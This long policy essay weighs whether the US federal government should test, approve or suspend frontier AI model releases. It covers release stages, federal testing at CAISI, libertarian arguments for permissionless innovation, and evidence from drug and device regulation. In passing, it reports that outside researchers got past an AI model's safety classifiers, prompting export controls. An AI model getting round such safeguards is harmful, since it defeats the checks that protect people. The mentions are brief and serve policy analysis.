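# Should the US Government Stay Out of Frontier AI Releases? The Case for Minimal Federal Oversight and Its Critics

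## What would it mean for the federal government to stay out of AI releases?

In the United States, the company that builds an AI model normally decides when to release it, and no federal statute requires it to ask permission first. Whether that should continue is an old question, but it became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials began to discuss whether a federal office should examine such models before release and perhaps hold some back. Libertarians and advocates of rapid innovation replied that companies should keep the decision, because federal review would cause delays and political favouritism. Their critics answer that a company would not bear all the harm if its model contributed to a catastrophe.

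The dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A model at the frontier this year will soon be ordinary even if it doesn't change, so any rule for frontier models needs a threshold that is kept up to date. The Center counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

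### How a release proceeds

Training a model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the file can run the model, while everyone else has to send requests to the computers of someone who has it. A company releases a model by making it available to outsiders, either by sharing the file or by accepting their requests. Whether anyone can undo a release depends mostly on who has the file.

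Before a company releases a finished model, its staff test and use it, and the company can switch it off at any time. A rule about releases does not cover this internal use. This is a real limitation, because a model connected to the internet can do damage before it is released.

The developer may next give access to selected partners. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 only to a small number of organisations that would use it to defend computer systems, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer knows such partners by name and can cut any of them off.

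General access opens a model to anyone with an account. On the same day, Anthropic gave general access to Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Users of a hosted model like this never receive the weights, so the company can still withdraw it. Anthropic had to do so within three days. Federal export controls barred foreign nationals from both models, and because the company could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed officials, and it reopened Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic could not take back what users had already obtained, such as code the model had written.

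With open weights, the company publishes the model file itself, as the Chinese developer Z.ai does. Nobody can recall the model after that, so the company's last chance to reconsider is just before the upload. It can later publish a safer version, but the old copies will still work, and people who run them can remove the safeguards.

Not every model passes through all these steps. Anthropic stops at general access, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeats the division it made in June: Fable 5.2 is for all users, and Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply and pass a check. An official who wanted to judge "the release" of a model would therefore have to say which release, with which safeguards, and to whom. The case for deciding beforehand is also much stronger when the decision can't be reversed. A mistake with a hosted model may do serious damage, but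 somebody can stop the damage from growing.

### Seven possible federal roles

A government can do nothing, require every company to get its permission, or adopt one of several arrangements in between. The examples below of compulsory disclosure and Chinese approval come from *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), an attack on approval requirements from the free-market James Madison Institute.

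| Federal role | What the government may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, even after harm | A thief empties bank accounts with a model's help, and no federal law applies |
| General law only | Enforce the criminal and civil law that binds everyone | Federal prosecutors charge the thief with computer fraud |
| Voluntary testing | Evaluate a model if the company agrees | OpenAI and Anthropic have given federal evaluators access under agreements since 2024 |
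| Compulsory disclosure | Demand information about a model | President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, made developers share safety test results |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Insist on testing, but not stop the release | An imagined law gives evaluators 30 days with each model, whatever they find |
| Power to suspend | Order a company to halt or withdraw a model | The export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to take two models offline |
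| Pre-release approval | Keep every model off the market until an authority says yes | China requires a security assessment and registration before a public launch |

The options in the table run from weak to strong. Testing and disclosure give officials information, but only suspension and approval let them stop a release. With a power to suspend, officials must act to stop a model's release, whereas approval, which many writers call licensing, holds every model back until they act. A slow or understaffed agency therefore delays every release under approval, even if it never refuses one. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had approval in mind in the spring of 2026 when he spoke of models "proven safe" before release and compared the idea to the review of new medicines, according to Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving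 Safety*.

Governments also move along this scale, often toward stricter oversight. Loesel cites China, where a light registration requirement became licensing once regulators began withholding approval until a model's answers satisfied them. Chinese officials face few courts or political rivals that might have stopped them, so the example is weaker evidence about the US government than Loesel suggests.

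*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how federal purchasing can turn voluntary testing into a requirement. The frontier developers sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency can begin by giving bidders credit for taking part in voluntary testing, and later make participation a condition of bidding. Federal cloud security followed this path. FedRAMP, the programme through which agencies authorise cloud services, started as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling those services to the government, and was eventually written into statute. A company with no federal business, direct or through its customers, could ignore such a requirement, but few frontier developers are in that position.

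### What federal testers have done since 2024

Voluntary testing is the only role on the scale with a standing federal office, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. The office began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established after its 2023 executive order on AI. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release and give feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes as not legally binding.

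Under President Trump the office became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and shifted its focus towards national security. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the older agreements continued in renegotiated form. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. If the results are bad, the company decides what to do about them, and NIST calls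 any resulting changes "voluntary product improvements".

CAISI also helps build the tests. It worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they answered in most scenarios, even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the test data private because a model that has seen a test in training will do well on it for the wrong reason. The need to keep tests private is one practical argument for having official testers.

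In the autumn of 2026 the office changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches President Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Most of the writing on releases still uses the older name, CAISI. The terms of the office's work remain voluntary. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include making agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" in fields such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The office is therefore supposed to both test American models and advocate for them abroad.

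The public learns little of the results. Tillipman cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told CAISI in June to halt public reporting on its assessments, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that the office has stopped publishing its research. NIST does list a CAISI assessment of Z.ai's Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what a person can do. But to learn CAISI's opinion of new American models, outsiders may have to rely on what the developers choose to repeat. Anthropic, for example, wrote that CAISI researchers agreed Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

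### Why a release might concern people outside the company

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it. A driver who puts off replacing worn brakes saves money, but the cyclist in front bears part of the risk. Similarly, a developer earns revenue from releasing a model, but an attacker may use it against a hospital that never bought it. Releases can also benefit outsiders. When a defender uses a model to find a flaw in common software and the maker fixes it, everyone who runs that software gains, and the model's developer cannot charge them for it. Holding a model back therefore harms outsiders by depriving them of such benefits, just as releasing it may harm them.

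An information gap here is a difference in what companies, officials and the public know about a model's abilities and risks. The developer knows most about how it trained the model and what its own tests found, intelligence agencies hold classified knowledge of threats, and the public usually knows least. Sometimes a third party finds what the developer missed. Amazon's researchers, for example, got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's report led to the June export controls.

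Rules can deal with such problems before release or after harm. A restaurant, for example, needs a permit before it opens, and a diner who falls ill can sue it afterwards. The permit may prevent the illness, but it burdens clean kitchens as well as dirty ones. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm done, burdens clean kitchens much less, but it works only if the diner can show which meal made her ill and the owner has the money to pay. Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, favours rules that apply after harm for AI, and compares models to publications, which Americans may issue without permission but must answer for if they defame or defraud. A power to suspend a model falls between the two, since officials can use it after release but before anyone is harmed.

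### Three claims that often run together

Someone who wants the federal government to stay out of AI releases may oppose only federal approval. Castro takes this position and, in the same article, asks Congress to give CAISI more money for testing. Loesel also opposes approval and endorses a proposal that developers share models with CAISI a few weeks before release if those models have materially new abilities.

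A demand for no federal testing goes further, because it would end CAISI's agreements with the companies. Someone who doesn't object to the tests themselves may still make this demand for fear of what the tests could lead to. In May 2026, technology leaders reportedly got the White House to cancel the signing of an early version of its June executive order. Tillipman writes that one of the concerns was that voluntary review could become licensing.

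Having no federal role at all would mean doing without federal prosecutors and courts too. Neither Castro nor Loesel asks for this, and Castro's argument depends on laws that punish harm after it happens. Anyone who consistently opposed all federal involvement would also have to give up preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because a statute that stopped California from regulating AI would itself be a federal intervention.

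Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If federal review takes months, that is a reason not to require approval, but hardly a reason to oppose a test that runs while the company finishes its own preparations. If officials punish companies they dislike, there is as much reason to distrust a power to suspend releases as a power to approve them. If CAISI's tests turn out to miss most dangers, that would weaken the case for approval more than the case for voluntary testing, because an approving agency would have to base its decisions on the same tests.

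### Who decides in December 2026

Formally, the company decides when to release a model. The executive order of June 2 disclaims any licensing requirement, and Congress has not enacted one. In practice, the leading developers consult the executive branch first, under a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August but had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They also have the export controls in mind, which are a large part of why the Center for American Progress speaks of de facto licensing. It is less clear who makes the final decision for the government. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency determine which models the framework covers. CAISI, the federal AI testing agency, has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.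 A bill to put the agency into law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff now report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials there. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the members of a new body under the director of national intelligence. A few people in the executive branch, using criteria they have not published, can therefore probably get a developer to change its release date.

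## Why do some argue that releasing a model should need no permission?

Opponents of federal approval mostly argue that a company should be free to release a new model while nobody knows whether it will do serious damage. Few of them say that frontier models are harmless. They rely on ideas about markets and safety that are decades older than the models.

### A presumption in favour of release

Adam Thierer, now a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, gave the position its best-known form. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that people should be free to try new technologies without officials' prior approval unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm to society. Lesser problems, he says, can be dealt with as they appear. He contrasts this approach with the precautionary principle, which in the strict version he attacks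 keeps an invention off the market until its developer proves that it will harm nobody. In a Technology Liberation Front blog post, *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he compares his default to a traffic light that is closer to green than to red.

Suppose a company's tests leave it unclear whether a beginner could use its new model to write a damaging computer virus. Under the precautionary principle, the model stays in the laboratory until someone shows that it is safe, whereas under permissionless innovation the company can sell it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome when the evidence is poor, as it usually is with a new technology.

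Thierer places that burden on the regulator partly because people can always imagine a worst case, so a developer who had to rule out every one would never release anything. He also argues that society learns to handle a technology largely by using it, and loses that chance when officials block it in advance. Finally, he distrusts the alarm that inventions tend to cause. He argues that people overrate memorable dangers, that news outlets and campaigners gain from frightening them, and that established firms use the fear to hold off new rivals.

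Several of Thierer's examples are consumer services such as Uber and Airbnb. Another is 23andMe's $99 home genetic test, which the Food and Drug Administration ordered the company in 2013 to stop marketing as a source of health information. When a product like this fails, it usually hurts a few people at a time and the firm can fix it. Thierer recognises that some technologies are different. He calls permissionless innovation "not an absolutist position" and notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas. He thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he would have officials decide using a benefit-cost analysis.

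For a frontier model, that list of conditions and the benefit-cost analysis can give different answers. Suppose a hypothetical release has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would cost $500 billion. The attack is improbable, so it fails the first condition on the list, but a benefit-cost analysis would still count an expected loss of $5 billion. If a month of extra testing halved that risk, the testing would be worthwhile as long as the delay cost less than $2.5 billion. The analysis is the better guide in such a case because it accounts for the size of a harm as well as its likelihood.

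Putting the burden of proof on officials also creates a practical problem, because the company holds most of the evidence they need to make a compelling case against a release. If the company may refuse both to share its results and to allow outside tests, officials can hardly ever make that case, however dangerous the model is. So Thierer's rule works better with federal testers.

### What users know and officials don't

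The presumption leaves open why many users should judge a technology better than an expert office, and defenders of free release can turn to the economist Friedrich Hayek for an answer. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued against central planning of the economy. Hayek wrote that a planner would need facts that are scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. A shipper knows which vessels are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone tomorrow. Officials can't gather such knowledge as statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things whose differences may matter. Hayek would leave the decision to the person on the spot, who learns what is happening elsewhere from prices. If a source of tin dries up, for example, the price rises, and manufacturers use less tin without hearing why.

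A similar argument applies to a general-purpose model, since its developer can't know most of the ways people will use it. A nurse who schedules a ward's shifts knows which part of the job wastes her afternoon, and she can find out in ten minutes whether a model does it well. A government office that weighed the benefits before release would have to guess at them and would probably miss uses like the nurse's.

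Users also discover faults in released models. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Lyons (2026) rejects the comparison with medicines. He argues that a drug has fixed chemistry and measurable risks, while a language model's behaviour depends on an almost unlimited range of inputs. Even developers with full access to their own models cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons concludes that a federal certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security", and he would rather let standards develop through experience and lawsuits over real injuries.

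Hayek conceded that "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position" to command scientific knowledge. Whether a model can find unknown flaws in banking software is much closer to a scientific question than to the nurse's question about her rota. The answer is the same everywhere, and specialists can test for it. The executive order of June 2 directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark for this kind of ability. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* calls the benchmark worthwhile and objects only that the review built on it is voluntary. Hayek's essay is a good reason to let users decide what a model is for, but a much weaker objection to having experts measure a few dangerous abilities.

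Prices also leave out externalities, such as the harm to a hospital attacked with a model it never bought. The many users who find good uses for a model will find bad ones too. Before a release, nobody has those users' knowledge yet, so the choice is between the judgment of a few managers and that of a few officials. If developers cannot predict how a model will fail, as Lyons says, their assurance that it is ready also deserves some doubt. A release to selected partners is a partial remedy, because the developer can learn from users while it can still cut off their access.

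### Learning from harm instead of predicting it

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that taking risks makes a society safer. He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means recovering from harm and learning from it. A town on a river, for example, can put its money into a flood wall or into ambulances, trained crews and savings. The wall is probably the better purchase if a flood comes, but it is useless in a fire or an epidemic, when the crews would still help.

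Wildavsky and Wildavsky's encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* sets out what each strategy needs. Anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires resources that people can use for any purpose, such as wealth, knowledge and competent organisations. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), the sociologist James Short reviews Wildavsky's book and reports that Wildavsky recommended anticipation only where people can both predict the change and know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, Wildavsky advised leaning towards resilience.

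Wildavsky had two main reasons to think that a society of risk-takers would be safer. The first is that the same product can both protect people and harm them, so a rule that blocks a risky new product also blocks any protection it would have brought, and older hazards continue to do harm. The second is that trial and error makes a society richer, and richer people live longer. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite the lawyer Peter Huber's estimate that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. They also point out that the American death rate from accidents has halved since 1900.

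Short accepts much of this but doubts that the record proves as much as Wildavsky claimed. Society keeps getting safer while it adopts new technologies, so Wildavsky inferred that their benefits must outweigh their dangers. Short replies that public health improved partly because governments monitored it, which is a form of anticipation, so the long decline in deaths is evidence for a mixture of the two strategies. He also objects that Wildavsky added up gains and losses across a whole society and paid little attention to who bears them. The people harmed by an experiment may not be the ones who chose to run it or who profit from it.

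Short also warns that backups protect a system only if they fail independently. Wildavsky thought that competition and spare parts make a system robust because one part can fail while the rest carry on. That works for restaurants trying different recipes, since one can fail without the others, and the others can learn from it. But if a thousand hospitals run the same software, they all have the same flaw, and an attacker who finds it with a model's help can hit all of them in a week.

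### When nobody can undo the error

Trial and error works if people survive the error, notice it, trace it to its cause and change course. They often can with a hosted model, because the developer sees much of what users do and can withdraw the model. Open weights stay in circulation, so people can keep misusing them even after everyone has learned of the danger. Trial and error works even less well for a mass-casualty attack, because the people killed cannot learn from the error, and an engineered disease would keep spreading after the company had switched the model off.

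Wildavsky had made an exception for such dangers ten years before his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread through it and cause a catastrophe, and wrote that there "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Thierer's list of exceptions also includes irreversible catastrophes. Critics can therefore accept the same principle and disagree only about whether a particular model, released in a particular way, belongs among the exceptions.

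Winter and Bullock (2026) share many of Thierer's instincts but raise this point against him in *Radical Optionality*. They think governments overregulated nuclear power and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. But nobody wants private citizens to buy nuclear weapons freely. They argue that if AI becomes as important to warfare as nuclear fission, a wholly hands-off policy on AI will be just as hard to defend as one on nuclear weapons. They infer that people who support such a policy usually doubt, without saying so, that AI will become that powerful. The analogy is limited because general-purpose models have thousands of peaceful uses, unlike nuclear weapons, which have almost none.

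Winter and Bullock do not conclude that the government should license models now. They argue that officials are bad at predicting technology and that rules written too early tend to persist. They would have the government first hire experts, arrange secure testing and obtain flexible legal powers, then regulate only if the danger becomes clear. This is a serious amendment to Thierer's rule that problems can wait, because an agency needs years to build such capacity, and one that starts once the harm is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

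### The protection that a withheld model would have given

Defenders of free release reply that holding a model back can also cause irreversible harm. A flaw in a hospital's software exists whether or not anyone releases a model that can find it. If the hospital gets the model, its staff can find the flaw and fix it. If officials hold the model back and a criminal finds the flaw by other means, patients could be harmed through a flaw the staff could have fixed. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* (2026) argues more generally that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed for longer while they wait for the most powerful tools.

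Requiring permission to release a model may not delay criminals' access to one. Castro expects foreign developers to keep publishing open-weight models that American rules do not reach. He also points out that attackers already exploit outdated systems without advanced AI, and he would put the effort into repairing those systems. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that a campaign to keep advanced models away from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from such repairs.

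This reply is strong in cybersecurity, but it depends on defenders being quicker than attackers. A model may find a flaw within hours, while a hospital needs weeks to install the fix on machines it can't easily switch off. If a company releases the model to everyone on the same day, attackers and defenders start together. In April Anthropic instead gave Mythos first to a small coalition that included Amazon and Google, through Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences. Lyons presents this as proof that no federal mandate was necessary, since the company found the problem and acted on it unprompted. One case doesn't establish that companies will usually do so. Glasswing also shows that defenders can have a model before the public does. The loss of defensive uses is therefore a powerful objection to taking a model away from everyone, as the June export controls did. It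 is a much weaker objection to a short delay in general release while defenders get a head start, provided that the head start extends beyond a few large companies to defenders such as rural hospitals, which were not in the coalition.

The reply is weaker in biology, because people can't be protected as quickly as software can be patched. A model may help researchers develop a vaccine, but they still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, and an outbreak could be well under way by then. Anthropic treated biology as a special case. The economist Tyler Cowen, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, wrote in The Free Press that Fable 5 was designed to hand biology questions to Opus 4.8, a less powerful model.

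### Where the opponents of approval stand

Supporters of these arguments favor quite different federal roles. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) welcomed the June order, which lets developers work with federal agencies for up to 30 days before a release. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he praised it for not demanding a "federal permission slip" for every model, but warned that a review based on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and that a future administration might use the review to pressure developers over lawful content. Stout doubts that any single release adds much danger, because models seem to get better gradually at finding flaws. But many small improvements can add up to a model that succeeds where earlier ones failed.

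Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute wants legislation and sees room for a light-touch law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) notes that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed rules, while the president, who could veto any bill, does not. According to Winter and Bullock, Thierer now thinks government should approach AI by enforcing existing law and encouraging voluntary standards.

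| Writer | What he accepts or proposes | What he opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer, R Street Institute | Existing law and voluntary standards, with exceptions for catastrophic harm | Precaution as the default |
| Lyons, AEI | Lawsuits over actual injuries, and self-policing by companies | Federal vetting and approval |
| Castro, Center for Data Innovation | Voluntary testing, with more money for CAISI | Approval before release |
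| Stout, ICLE | Voluntary review before release | Licensing, open or disguised |
| Londoño, Cato Institute | A light-touch federal statute | Heavy-handed regulation |

Cowen wrote that the June order suspending Fable 5 was the kind of move that "could cripple AI progress", and he thought the model's danger was debatable even if users had got past some of its safeguards. Thierer also objected to the order, though he had little sympathy for Anthropic. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he acknowledged that the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington".

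Published arguments against even voluntary testing are rare. Only Aaron Poynton, an AI executive who also directs the American Society for AI, clearly makes the case at length, in the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026). Like Tillipman, he expects federal purchasing to turn an optional review into an expected one. He also expects pressure from companies' lawyers, who will ask whether skipping the review is risky, and from investors, who will take participation as a sign of responsibility. He wants the government to punish people who misuse AI and remove obstacles such as slow permits and energy shortages, but stay out of the release cycle. He was writing on June 1 about a draft with a 90-day review, and the order that President Trump signed the next day cut the review to a maximum of 30 days.

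Others may share Poynton's view without having published it. In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that for several days observers thought the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and others had stopped the order by lobbying against it. He calls them the "My Offer Is Nothing" faction. But Musk's company xAI had signed its own agreement with CAISI in May, so opposing the order did not necessarily mean opposing testing.

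Poynton's prediction looked more accurate by the end of June. Dean Ball argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an approval process in practice. He cited the withdrawal of Fable 5 and a government request that limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. But Poynton's remedy would not have prevented the Fable 5 episode. Officials acted on a report from Amazon's researchers and used export controls, neither of which required a testing agreement. If CAISI stopped testing models, officials could still use export controls but would know less about the models they were restricting.

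## What does a government review cost in time and lost benefits?

The actual delay to a company would differ from both the 30 days that the June order allows for federal review and the 90 in its earlier draft. A 30-day review may cause no delay if officials work while the company finishes its own tests, but it can add months if the company has to wait its turn, repeat its tests or come back with every update.

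### How a review slows a product

Part of the delay comes from queueing. Suppose an office examines one model at a time and needs 30 days for each. If three companies submit models in the same week, the last waits 60 days for its review to start and gets an answer after 90, even if the office had nothing to do the month before. Extra staff would shorten the queue, which is one reason supporters of compulsory review want a larger CAISI. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year.

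A company usually takes longer to prepare the evidence for a review than the agency takes to read it. Carpenter and Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the main cost of approval is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides. A drug company, for example, tests a new compound on animals, then healthy volunteers, then patients. A frontier developer already tests its models for its own reasons, so a review adds only the tests the developer would otherwise have skipped.

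A company that doesn't know the standard loses more time, since it must either run tests nobody will ask for or risk submitting too few. Officials have a motive to ask for too many, because one who approves a harmful product may have to explain it to Congress, while people harmed by a delay seldom find out. In *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance repeats an old complaint that drug regulators demand unnecessary tests of unfamiliar products to protect themselves from blame.

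Updating a product can send a company back to the review queue, and the prospect of repeated reviews may stop it from starting a project. This deterrent effect is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count products that were never developed. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops in which businesses suspended further investment once decisions took more than six years. Much of the evidence is weaker. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the field, the belief that delays under Europe's device rules reduce innovation rested until 2026 largely on companies' own reports. Better studies compare an industry before and after a rule, compare it between two countries, or compare regulated products with similar ones that the rule did not cover.

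### Drugs

The best-known study of this kind is about the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, and they removed the time limit.

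Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs based on new compounds each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the decline was due to the 1962 drug amendments, he built a statistical model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing effective drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

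This result depends heavily on a model with only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, and Peltzman's conclusion holds only if it would have recovered without them. A comparison with Britain supports him. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. According to a Cato Institute article on drug approval, developing a drug cost $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and the time needed had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

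Peltzman studied the effect of requiring companies to prove that a drug works, which takes large trials, and he left drug safety to a separate work. The earlier law is a closer parallel to most proposals for frontier AI, which would have officials look for dangers and let customers judge whether a model is useful. Under that law, the government reviewed drugs for safety by a deadline, and the number of new drugs reached its postwar peak. The FDA also used the law to keep thalidomide off the American market, though some doctors had received the drug for trials.

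In 1992 Congress tried to speed up FDA drug reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, companies pay fees with their applications and the agency has targets for how soon it must act on them. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales, review times and safety withdrawals to estimate the effect. They put the gain to companies and patients at $14 billion to $31 billion, and the health benefit at 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that at most 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. They considered this an extreme upper bound because they had attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

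The bound was probably still far too low, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. Based on patient records from the health provider Kaiser Permanente, the arthritis drug Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, 44% of them fatal. Philipson and colleagues assumed that each such death took about 16 years of life. At that rate, between 600,000 and a million life-years were lost to Vioxx alone, at least twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

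An FDA official dismissed these figures as the product of a mathematical model, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. But a single mistake about a widely used product can cancel the benefits of many years of quick, correct decisions, so judging fast review by its ordinary results tends to overrate it. The benefits of speed can be just as concentrated in a few cases. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the same question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

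The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. A useless drug can pass a trial by luck, and the usual standard limits the chance of that to 2.5%. A stricter limit would stop more useless drugs but reject more good ones. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used data on how much harm each disease does to find the limit that minimized the expected harm from both mistakes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone whose case is advanced, they would accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance that a useless drug gets through. For prostate cancer they would accept only 1.2% to 1.5%, so by their estimate the FDA's standard is too lax there. An earlier version of the study with the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), gave a limit of 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver.

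A uniform review of frontier models would probably have the same fault, being too strict for some releases and too lax for others. But drugs and models differ in who bears the risk. A dying patient who tries a doubtful drug risks mainly her own life, so she has a good claim to a looser standard. A company that wants a new model sooner doesn't, because an attacker may use the model against somebody else.

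### Medical devices

Frontier models are new by definition, so it matters how regulators treat the first product of its kind. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared companies that pioneered a type of medical device with those that followed them. The pioneers spent 34% longer in review, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. According to an account of the study by the Smith School of Business at Queen's University in Canada, the extra wait used up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself.

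Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, and that they fell when the FDA published objective guidelines. The first applicant seems to wait longer mostly because nobody has settled what an application should contain, and less because officials need time to understand the technology. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* describes a related problem with medical software in Europe, where a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market.

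The June order relies on a classified benchmark, so developers can't prepare for it the way device makers prepare for a published guideline. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish which abilities they test, what access they need and what results would worry them. If Stern's finding holds for AI, publishing these details would save companies a good deal of time with little loss of security.

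Researchers have also asked whether device regulation as a whole is too strict. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, examined what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device and not others. Companies brought out more and better new technologies in the types with relaxed rules, and small and inexperienced firms gained the most. A Cato Institute brief on this research extends the result to 2,500 other types of device and estimates the lost benefits at up to $55 billion a year. That estimate assumes the other types would respond in the same way, but the FDA probably relaxed its rules first where review was doing the least good.

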